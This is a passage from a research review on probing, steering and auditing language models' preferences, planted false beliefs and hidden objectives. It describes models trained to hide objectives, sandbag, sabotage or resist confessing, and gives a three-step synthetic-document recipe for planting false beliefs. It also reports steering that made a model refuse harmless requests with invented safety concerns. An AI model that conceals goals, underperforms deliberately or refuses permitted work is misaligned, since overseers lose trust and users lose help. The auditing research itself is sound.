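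A model's choices between described outcomes may also have little influence on its other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. They then had the models write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations) and told them that the sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Blind judges compared entries written for outcomes the model ranked high with entries for outcomes it ranked low. The entries for high-ranked outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

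The models were capable of better work, since pieces written after a plea for effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Pieces written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% against pieces with no stated cause. So the judges could detect differences in quality, and the stated cause could affect quality.

A conscientious translator might work equally hard for any charity, so the null result doesn't show that the models lack preferences. But it conflicts with the idea that they pursue high-utility outcomes whenever they can. Mazeika and colleagues had found some support for that idea using open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Unlike the competition, which offers an incentive, those questions still require the model to make a choice.

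### A direction that predicts which task a model picks

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked, so each choice had an immediate consequence. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections, including real ChatGPT conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility for each task from the choices of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. Then they trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict a task's utility from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. Each of these prompts contained only one task, so the probe couldn't rely on detecting a decision between two tasks.

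The researchers wanted to know whether the probe had found an evaluative representation, meaning a representation of how favourable something is to the model in its current context. Representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They required the probe's direction, which they call the preference vector, to predict what the model prefers, give a different reading when the preference changes, and change the model's choices when added to its activations.

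*Predicting preferences.* The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen. On topics left out of its training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe could predict utilities fairly well just from what a task is about, since models tend to avoid harmful requests. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts text into numbers summarising its content. The probes on Gemma and Qwen beat this baseline, by a wider margin on unseen topics. Gilg and colleagues admit that the encoder's probe may also have learned something evaluative, because they trained it on the same utilities.

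Telling the model "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" changed how often it picked tasks about cheese, and the probe's scores changed with its choices (a correlation of about 0.95). A probe that only detected cheese in both the instruction and the task might produce the same result. So the researchers also gave the model conflicting preferences, such as loving cheese but finding maths tedious, and tested maths problems about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography from liking a subject to disliking it. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching that subject had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

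To test whether the direction affects Gemma's choices, the researchers had it choose between two tasks in each of 150 pairs. They added the direction to the activations for the words of one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that Gemma picked a given task was about 0.01 when they subtracted the direction from that task and about 0.99 when they added it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths after looking at the results, which may slightly exaggerate the effect at the extremes but can't explain so large an effect.

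Steering only one task worked less well. When both tasks were harmless, steering one down reliably made Gemma pick the other, but steering one up made Gemma only slightly more likely to pick it. Gemma may already rate most harmless tasks highly, which would leave little room to raise their ratings.

Other experiments on Gemma suggest that it evaluates the tasks first and then records its choice at the end of the prompt. Steering the activations at the words of the tasks worked best between layers 17 and 26. The researchers also swapped the order of the two tasks in the prompt and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. This often reversed the choice, but only at later layers, mainly 28 to 34.

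That record appears to have two parts. Copying activations from all the layers at once flipped the choice in about 84% of cases. Replacing both tasks with unrelated ones reduced this to 31%, so part of the record must encode only whether to pick the first or the second task. Relabelling the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 reduced it only to 75%, which suggests that the rest identifies the preferred task.

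### Preference, approval or correctness

The probe learned only from choices between tasks, yet it also separates true statements from false ones. Among statements that both models classify correctly, true ones scored 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones on Gemma and 1.27 higher on Qwen. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, Gemma's probe would score a random true statement above a random false one about 91% of the time. The probe's direction might therefore represent correctness or general approval rather than preference.

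Correctness can't be the whole explanation, because a request for a poem is neither true nor false. A prompt describing Gemma as a compulsive liar also reversed the gap between true and false statements, from 1.9 to −1.84. Such a prompt should reverse which statements suit the model's role, but not its record of what is true.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* that language models represent general approval. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed 175 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Steering the model along this direction changed whether it called news headlines positive or negative. It also changed the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

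The same direction tracked whether simple statements about alphabetical order were true. The statements' positions along it had a correlation of 0.995 with their positions along a separately derived truth direction. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model uses one axis for both what is good and what is true. Pushing the model away from the right answer could make it invent a reason for the wrong one, such as claiming that "i" comes before "h" to justify putting "ice" before "house".

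The high correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. If two directions each separate true statements from false ones into distant groups, positions along them will be highly correlated even if the directions differ. The model's answers in most of these tasks were also affirmative or negative, so the axis might represent saying yes. This would explain why it applied to facts, values and headlines but not to fruit.

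Gilg and colleagues' results are harder to explain as a tendency to say yes, because the model could accept both tasks in each pair. A more plausible alternative is that the probe detects general approval rather than preference. Approval and preference can diverge, as when a lazy student admires a difficult proof but chooses an easier question. Researchers could test this by asking a model to rate tasks for merit as well as choose between them, then checking whether the probe's scores match the ratings or the choices when the two differ.

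### Whose preference it is

Chatbots normally play a helpful assistant, but a prompt can make the same network play another character. Gilg and colleagues used six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and an "evil" character who enjoys cruelty. They gave Gemma conversations in which the reply carried out a harmful request, and matching ones with a harmless request. When Gemma played the assistant, the score computed from its activations was on average 4.52 points lower for the harmful conversations than for the harmless ones. With the evil persona, it was 1.15 points higher for the harmful conversations.

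With no persona, the text encoder's probe also scored harmful conversations lower, by 3.23 points, and with the evil persona it still scored them 1.01 points lower. The content of the conversation therefore doesn't easily explain the reversal. However, the reversal occurred only on Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations after the reply. When they read Gemma's activations at the end of the user's message, or Qwen's at either position, the evil persona narrowed the gap without reversing it.

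The direction also predicts other personas' choices. The utilities of the evil persona and the assistant had a correlation of −0.146, so a probe that always predicted the assistant's preferences would do worse than guessing on the evil persona. The probe trained on the assistant had a correlation of 0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, which is weak and accounts for only about 6% of the variation. In all 42 ways of training on one of the seven personas and testing on another, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's own utilities did. Steering gave stronger evidence, moving the average probability of picking a task from about 0.05 to 0.95 across the six added personas.

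The direction thus seems to partly encode the preference ranking of whichever character the model is playing, but probes are biased towards the persona they were trained on. When neither persona was the assistant, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of its training persona and 0.43 with those of the persona in use. Some people suspect that one underlying agent plays every persona, in which case probes' predictions might shift towards a common set of preferences. Gilg and colleagues found no such shift towards the assistant's preferences.

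An obvious objection is that the direction represents compliance with the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues make several replies:

- They trained the probe without any persona prompt.
- Steering could make the evil persona choose helpful tasks. If the direction only increased compliance, adding it should have favoured the harmful task whichever task they steered.
- Steering still worked when the persona prompt came earlier in the conversation.
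- A probe trained on the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B beat the utility-correlation baseline on 11 versions that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, with no persona prompt.
- Steering whole conversations led to two different kinds of refusal. With the direction subtracted, Gemma turned down harmless requests because of invented safety concerns. With it added, Gemma sometimes turned down work that it described as beneath it.

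These replies are evidence against a direction for compliance in general, but the direction could still mark a task as one that the current character is supposed to pick. Adding it to a helpful task would then make the evil persona choose that task because it seemed to fit its role. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instructions. But a structure that ranks tasks by how well they fit a role, and guides the model's choices accordingly, still meets the functional definition of a preference. The preference would belong to the character, and a different prompt would give the network a different one.

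Characters trained into the weights may use other directions. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, and its preferences changed as intended. The correlation was −0.10 between the assistant's probe and the sadist's utilities, and 0.05 between the sadist's probe and the assistant's utilities. Someone who used the assistant's probe to check such a model would learn almost nothing about its preferences, which matters if the model has a secretly trained objective. The probe also reads only the result of an evaluation during a run, and doesn't show where in the weights a persona's tastes are stored.

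### Good and bad states that affect later choices

Researchers can also use emotional language to find a direction for good and bad. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that they influence what it writes. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether steering with such a direction affects a choice made after the steering has stopped. They built the direction by subtracting a model's average activations for passages about states such as distress and dread from its average activations for passages about states such as contentment and relief.

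The model then "visited" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and wrote about each six times. The researchers steered it during visits to one zone, switched the steering off, and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, but it also made the descriptions more cheerful, which could explain the choice.

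Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all its descriptions without steering. They then fed the same text through it again and steered it only while it processed the passages about one zone. A language model keeps some of its intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the steering changed those stored results even though every word was the same. These changes moved the choice in the expected direction in five of seven models, and stronger steering had more effect. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects.

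This is good evidence that hidden activations influenced the choice, but those activations may act more like a belief than a preference. The effect was about the same size when the passages described someone else's visit, and as large when the model predicted the choice of a third person who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model represents the zone itself as good or bad. If so, a preference for good places must come from elsewhere, as the grid agent's preference for cheese came from weights later in the network than its record of the cheese's position.

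Training seems to affect this last step. In successive versions of OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent before the model had learned to follow instructions. It appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that uses pairs of answers with one labelled as better. Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect, although Gilg and colleagues could control its choices almost completely. A direction derived from emotional passages may therefore differ from one derived from choices, even if both seem to represent something good.

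### Separating cases and controlling choices

Qwen-3.5-122B passed Gilg and colleagues' first two tests but not the third. Their probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than it predicted Gemma's, but steering hardly affected Qwen's choices.

| Measure | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities at the layer steered | 0.874 | 0.946 |
| Change in the probability of picking a task, from steering down to steering up | 0.94 | 0.06 |

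The Qwen experiment used only ten pairs of tasks per layer, but increasing the steering strength up to 40 times didn't help. Qwen sends each piece of text through a selection of specialised subnetworks, which may make steering at one layer less effective. The direction could also be correlated with the utilities without Qwen using it to choose.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a similar gap when a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's. For example, the developer might ask for a reply in the data format JSON while the user asks for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the developer in only 10% of these conflicts. The best linear probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97% accuracy. Predictions based only on the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the instructions were 80% accurate, so much of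 the probe's accuracy required no access to the model's activations.

The researchers then tried to make the model follow the developer in four kinds of conflict. They counted only coherent replies, because one setting that seemed to work had mostly produced endless repetition.

| Direction added | Replies that followed the developer |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Direction that best separated the cases | 15.6% |
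| Probe for one kind of conflict | 11–26% |
| Average of the four probes, same strength | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, best strength | 53.0% |

The direction that best separated the cases had almost no effect. It came from a method that divides by the variance of the activations, so it may have the same fault as the ordinary regression probe on Mess3. Averaging four probes may have cancelled some of their individual quirks and kept what they shared. Even the average had little effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and side. These results come from one small model and four conflicts about format and style, so they may not apply to more serious disagreements.

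Training can also change how well probes separate answers without changing the model's behaviour much. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish the better answers in a feedback dataset from the worse ones. Direct preference optimisation made the answers harder for probes to separate in Qwen3-4B, although the model's average score on a conversation benchmark barely moved, from 7.35 to 7.39. The labels came from the dataset rather than from the models' own choices, so the result isn't direct evidence of what the models prefer.

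A direction that controls a choice may not be necessary for it. Gilg and colleagues removed the preference vector from Gemma's activations, and the model made the same choice in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at the layer where steering worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, between 4% and 25%. They also trained new probes after removing the first direction, and these predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics but failed on new ones. Their simplest explanation is that Gemma spreads its evaluation over several directions. Adding a strong signal along one of them can then override the rest, but deleting that direction would leave most of the preference in place.

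## Tests with facts and goals planted by researchers

An ordinary language model gets its beliefs and preferences from more text than anyone could read, so if a tool indicates that the model has a hidden goal of pleasing its users, nobody has a known answer to check that against. To test such tools, researchers train a false belief or a hidden objective into a model, then see whether someone who doesn't know what they planted can find it. They can count the right answers, and they can include unaltered models to measure how often a method raises a false alarm. They call the altered models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

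Planting a falsehood also lets researchers distinguish what the model relies on from what is true, since the two nearly always match on easy facts. This only works if the model has accepted the falsehood, so researchers have had to find ways to check that too.

### Planting a fact with synthetic documents

The most successful method is to generate thousands of documents that take the false claim for granted and train a model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has three steps:

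1. Start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model turn this description into 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. Add the same number of ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, as in its original training.

The documents for one claim cost about $80 to generate. A model trained on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions about the claim as one trained on the more varied documents, but was much less likely to use the claim in other reasoning.

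Slocum and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. The first was a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that stated the claim as persuasively as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another, much as Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

### How deeply a model believes a planted fact

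A model could learn to repeat a planted claim without believing it. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth. They tested whether the model uses the claim when reasoning about distantly related topics, whether it maintains the claim when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for known truths.

Researchers tested whether a model given a false baking temperature for cakes would use it in distantly related tasks. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the real one. Document training and prompting generally produced answers that fitted the planted claim, while AlphaEdit did not. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimate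 of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The scores leave out answers that the judge found ambiguous, so they may overstate how often the models used the planted claims.

The researchers challenged both the prompted models and the document-trained models. They told each model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage based on the planted claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained models mostly kept defending it and often tried to persuade the second model.

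More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before it answers, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words). It changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This may be only because developers haven't trained models to question their own beliefs, in which case future models could behave differently.

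Blatant falsehoods were harder to plant. The model given an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called the law an error when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a forum post, argues that language models don't have crisp beliefs, only a collection of belief-like tendencies, and that the main problem in this work is measuring them. That describes the gravity model well, but seems less apt for the cake model, whose tendencies were consistent across tests involving ovens, budgets and arguments.

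A model might also play along with a claim it doesn't accept. When Slocum and colleagues told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on plain questions but badly when they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning. So the challenges can expose at least this simple kind of pretence.

Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, and the models went back to the truth once the instruction was gone. The researchers suggest that a model can learn a falsehood as part of a role without changing what it says in its normal character. But opening every synthetic document with a warning that its contents were false hardly weakened the models' belief in the more plausible claims.

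*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid retraining a model for every claim. The researchers trained a model on synthetic documents, each preceded by a statement of the relevant fact, so that it would learn to accept whatever facts a prompt supplied. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the resulting beliefs held up less well under repeated push-back than beliefs planted by document training.

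### What probes find after a fact has been planted

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general-knowledge questions and applied it to the planted claims. The probe usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. However, it did the same for claims that appeared only in a prompt and that the model would readily abandon when challenged. The probe may therefore track what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which isn't necessarily a lasting belief.

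The result also doesn't rule out that the probe tracks common opinion. The synthetic text presents 450°F as a temperature that professional bakers universally accept, so a probe that tracked common opinion would change its output too.

The researchers then looked for a direction that could still separate planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a linear probe on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. The table shows the results for claims planted by document training.

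| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia gave up its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | no |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | not in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | yes |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | yes |

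More plausible planted claims looked more like ordinary knowledge. But the probe could detect a planted claim without detecting disbelief, because part of its direction tracked how normal a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. Including planted true claims controls for some effects of the training, but perhaps not this one. All of these tests required running the model.

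### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers usually test for planted goals with an auditing game, in which one group trains a model and another tries to discover what is wrong with it. In the best-known game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, a second network that rates answers during training. They instilled the objective with synthetic documents and reinforcement learning, and trained the model not to reveal it.

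Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. They used several techniques, including inspecting the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations. The game shows that people can find a concealed objective without being told what to look for, but not how much the internal evidence contributed, because the teams also had other evidence.

People can't replay the game once they have learned the answer, but automated agents can. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using such agents in place of the human teams. One agent solved the game in 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Another agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten behaviours planted in a different set of models.

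In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team investigated ten models but couldn't identify which were deliberately underperforming just by questioning them. Probes and sparse autoencoders looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming, so, as the paper warns, this is weak evidence that the tools would have worked during the game.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide the sabotage, so this was an easier test than finding a concealed objective.

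### How much internal tools add to questioning

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B to compare auditing tools. One version of the model secretly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, another tries to make users emotionally attached to it, and a third gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, using documents that describe it and conversations that demonstrate it.

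They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Some models learned to imitate evasive answers, while others learned by a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two options at each stage gave 56 models.

The auditor was an automated agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if at least one was right. When it could only talk to the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

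Five of the tools read or changed the model's activations. They included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The table shows how much these five tools changed the agent's success rate on average.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Change from internal tools |
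|---|---|---|
| Documents | imitation | up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | imitation | less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | down 3.8 points |

Better questioning helped far more. The most effective tool used another language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. This raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. The advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned their behaviour from conversations and had KTO training. On these models, no tool improved on conversation alone by more than 2.1 points.

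Some tools worked better on particular models than on average. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent detected this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, in 14 with an activation oracle, and in 15 with the best questioning tools.

Some failures came from the agent rather than the tools. In a model that cheats by hard-coding the answers to tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent had this evidence but asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might make better use of it. Steering towards honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

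The sparse autoencoders and activation oracles worked on activations from only 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered the rarer behaviours.

A method could also succeed on AuditBench without finding a goal, because some of the planted behaviours, such as becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, look like habits. Training could produce these behaviours without any structure that ranks outcomes, just as it may have produced reflexes in the Craftax agent.

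### Why narrow training is easy to spot

The main doubt about all these tests is that planting a fact or goal may make it unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 finetuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six played a game with a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

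The researchers ran each altered model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words by inserting them into a prompt and recording what the model produced. Between 20% and 80% of the top words related to the planted training, even though the web text was unrelated to it.

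Steering with the average differences revealed just as much. When the researchers steered the model with the planted preference for cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a cat coffee.

An automated agent then tried to work out what each model's extra training had been about. Graders scored its answers from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Broad subject found (grade 2 or more) | Specific details found (grade 4 or more) |
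|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no further questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These figures are less impressive as evidence about beliefs, because the agent could earn a 2 for a model with planted facts about cakes by saying that the training was about baking, without identifying any of the false beliefs. The activation differences are a good guide to the subject of the training, but a much weaker one to what the model learned about it.

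Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by shifting its activations towards cakes on every input. To test this, they reset the altered model's activations to the original model's values, but only along the trace's direction. The model's predictions got worse on the planted documents, so the shift had been helping there. On ordinary text, two of the three models predicted better without the shift. The result for the third was unclear because its activations had changed so much overall.

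Ordinary training covers many subjects, so it is less likely to produce a constant shift. When Minder and colleagues applied their method to broad chat training, they found little or no trace. A method that works on the planted models might therefore fail on a belief or goal that a model picked up during ordinary training. This may also partly explain why internal tools helped most on one group of document-trained models in AuditBench.

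Slocum and colleagues found a similar weakness in conversation. Asking a document-trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted fact. Models were about as likely to mention the fact when told that their recent training had been true as when told that it had been false. The fact came up readily, but the models hadn't recognised it as false.

### Making planted cases more realistic

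Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one ordinary document for every ten planted ones made the trace much weaker, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. But the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also believed the planted facts less firmly, so the weaker trace may partly reflect a weaker belief.

Besides mixing, Slocum and colleagues put the same tag at the start of every synthetic document and didn't train the model to predict the tag. The model could then learn to raise the planted subject only after the tag. This made the subject much less prominent without greatly weakening the belief. Their main experiments on belief depth used both remedies, so the objection about narrow training applies less to them, although the models still mentioned the planted subjects somewhat too often.

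In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They planted three quirks in small models with about a billion weights: false beliefs about cake baking, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

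Even so, some versions were far easier to read than others. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the type of model and the interpretability tool. A tool's high score may therefore depend largely on the test model's training method.

The most realistic way to plant a quirk was to rerun a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk worked into some of the data, which is possible because OLMo's developers published all of the data. This often produced models that were especially hard to interpret. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were usually even harder. These results support the suspicion that standard planted cases make interpretability tools look more effective than they are, at least for small models.

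But artificial training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that follow a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. The original training had made the models worse at conversation and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from that of the model they were trained from. One model, trained to answer only yes or no, could no longer give reasons for its decision.

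The researchers retrained these models with direct preference optimisation, which did less damage. The more a model's general abilities recovered, the easier its rule tended to become to find with the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the quirk was also easier to read in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, so something else about the training could explain both changes.

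A method's success on planted cases is therefore an unreliable estimate of its success on naturally acquired beliefs and goals, and the estimate could be too high or too low. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also treats it as unclear whether the benefits of interpretability tools carry over to behaviour that nobody planted.

The proposed remedies differ somewhat. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, while Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data indiscriminately because it can damage the model. These recommendations may be compatible, since Minder and colleagues mixed web text, rather than chat data, into synthetic documents.

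Wang and colleagues prefer to move the altered model part of the way back towards the original. Each weight becomes

new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × altered weight

where q is between 0 and 1. A q of 0.5 puts every weight halfway between the two models. Lower values preserve more of the original model but weaken the planted behaviour, so researchers have to look for a value that keeps enough of both. Wang and colleagues tried this on biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up from its training data, such as being too ready to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. It preserved the models' abilities and natural style better than the other training methods, and an automated auditor tended to find the bias more easily in models that had stayed closer to the original.

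## Reading beliefs and goals from weights before a model is run

The tests with planted facts and goals all ran the altered model, either to question it or to record its activations. A developer might want an answer before the finished model has processed anything. Some methods start from the weights instead, although most still run something at some stage.

### What the requirement allows

The requirement is that an inspector should reach a conclusion about a finished model's beliefs or goals without running that model on any input. It has to be about the finished model, because training consists of running a network on examples and adjusting its weights, so trained weights always come from a network that has already run many times. The difficulty depends on what else the inspector may use:

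- *Weights only.* She has the numbers and the formulas that combine them, as with the twelve weights of the grid agent.
- *Weights plus training history.* She also knows what went into the model. She might have the training data, or the original model from which someone made an altered version. With the original, she can subtract one set of weights from the other and study only the weight difference.
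- *Weights plus harmless runs.* She may run the model on inputs that she has good reason to think are safe, such as ordinary web pages or a string of meaningless symbols, but not on the inputs that worry her.

One reason to read a model's beliefs and goals from its weights before running it is that the run itself may do harm. A model that can send messages or execute code might act on a bad goal the first time it gets the chance. This risk applies mainly to runs in which the model can act. If a researcher feeds it a fixed text on a computer with no outside connection and records the activations, the run produces only numbers in a file. Isolating the model may therefore be safe enough, if the isolation works, and it is much easier than reading the weights.

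Isolation doesn't help with behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) is about backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger probably won't include it in her tests, which leaves methods based on activations with little evidence of the backdoor. The paper cites AxBench, a benchmark that tested how well such methods detect a concept. When the share of examples containing the concept fell from half to 1%, the score for sparse autoencoders dropped from 0.702 to 0.239, where 1 is perfect.

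Nobody can test a model on every input. A small language model might have a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens and process up to 512 of them at a time. That gives 50,277^512 possible full-length inputs, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

The argument against the requirement is that weights are hard to interpret without activations. A standing belief is something the weights would make active, so the obvious way to learn what it does is to activate it. Even Taufeeque and colleagues could make sense of the Sokoban agent's weights only after running it. An inspector who refuses to run the model at all loses this evidence and, if isolation works, gains little safety. It seems more sensible to search the weights for things that test inputs would miss, and to use harmless runs to find out what those things mean.

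### Locating and editing a single fact

Work on single facts first made it seem possible to find a belief's place in the weights. Meng and colleagues' experiment on the Eiffel Tower, published in 2022, used a method called causal tracing. Chalmers describes the steps:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" and run the model again, so that it no longer answers "Paris".
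3. Repeat the corrupted run many times, each time restoring the saved activations in a different place, and note which places bring "Paris" back.

Restoring the last word's activations just before the output works best, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer works second best, which suggested that the weights around that layer supply the fact.

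The tracing requires running the model, and the researcher has to know which fact she is looking for. Chalmers points out that it therefore can't list beliefs that nobody anticipated. It also seems to follow words rather than concepts, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately. It deals only with beliefs, though Chalmers thinks researchers could perhaps extend it to goals by tracing sentences that begin "My goal is that".

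Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes one matrix of weights, W, by adding a simple correction built from two vectors, u and v. For activations a, the layer's output becomes

W′a = Wa + u × (v · a)

The vector v picks out the subject. If the activations have no component along v, the second term is 0 and the layer's output doesn't change. When the model reads "The Eiffel Tower", the term adds a large multiple of u, which pushes the answer towards "Rome". A correction of this form is called *rank-one*.

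If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested this by predicting how well edits at different layers would succeed. Adding the tracing results to a prediction based on the edited layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in success. A successful edit at a layer is therefore poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

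A later paper, *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. Holmov and colleagues trained a mask that selects a small subset of the edited weights. This one mask reversed 80% of the edits used to train it and more than 70% of new ones. It couldn't have brought back so many different facts if the edits had erased them. They conclude that edits suppress old facts instead of overwriting them, and that this explains why edited models often fail to apply a change to related facts.

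Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* without changing the weights. They learned a reusable addition to the prompt that steers an edited model back towards the answers it gave before the edit. Across three models and five editing methods, it recovered about 80% of the facts tested.

After an edit, the weights may contain both the old fact and a change that stops the model from using it. An inspector who found only the old fact would expect the model to say "Paris", and one who found only the change wouldn't know that a prompt could make the model say "Paris" again.

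### Recovering an edit from the edited weights

An edit may be detectable in a model's weights, even if editing doesn't reveal where the model stores its own facts. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the answer an edit had inserted, such as "Rome", without knowing the subject, the prompt or the original values of the edited matrix.

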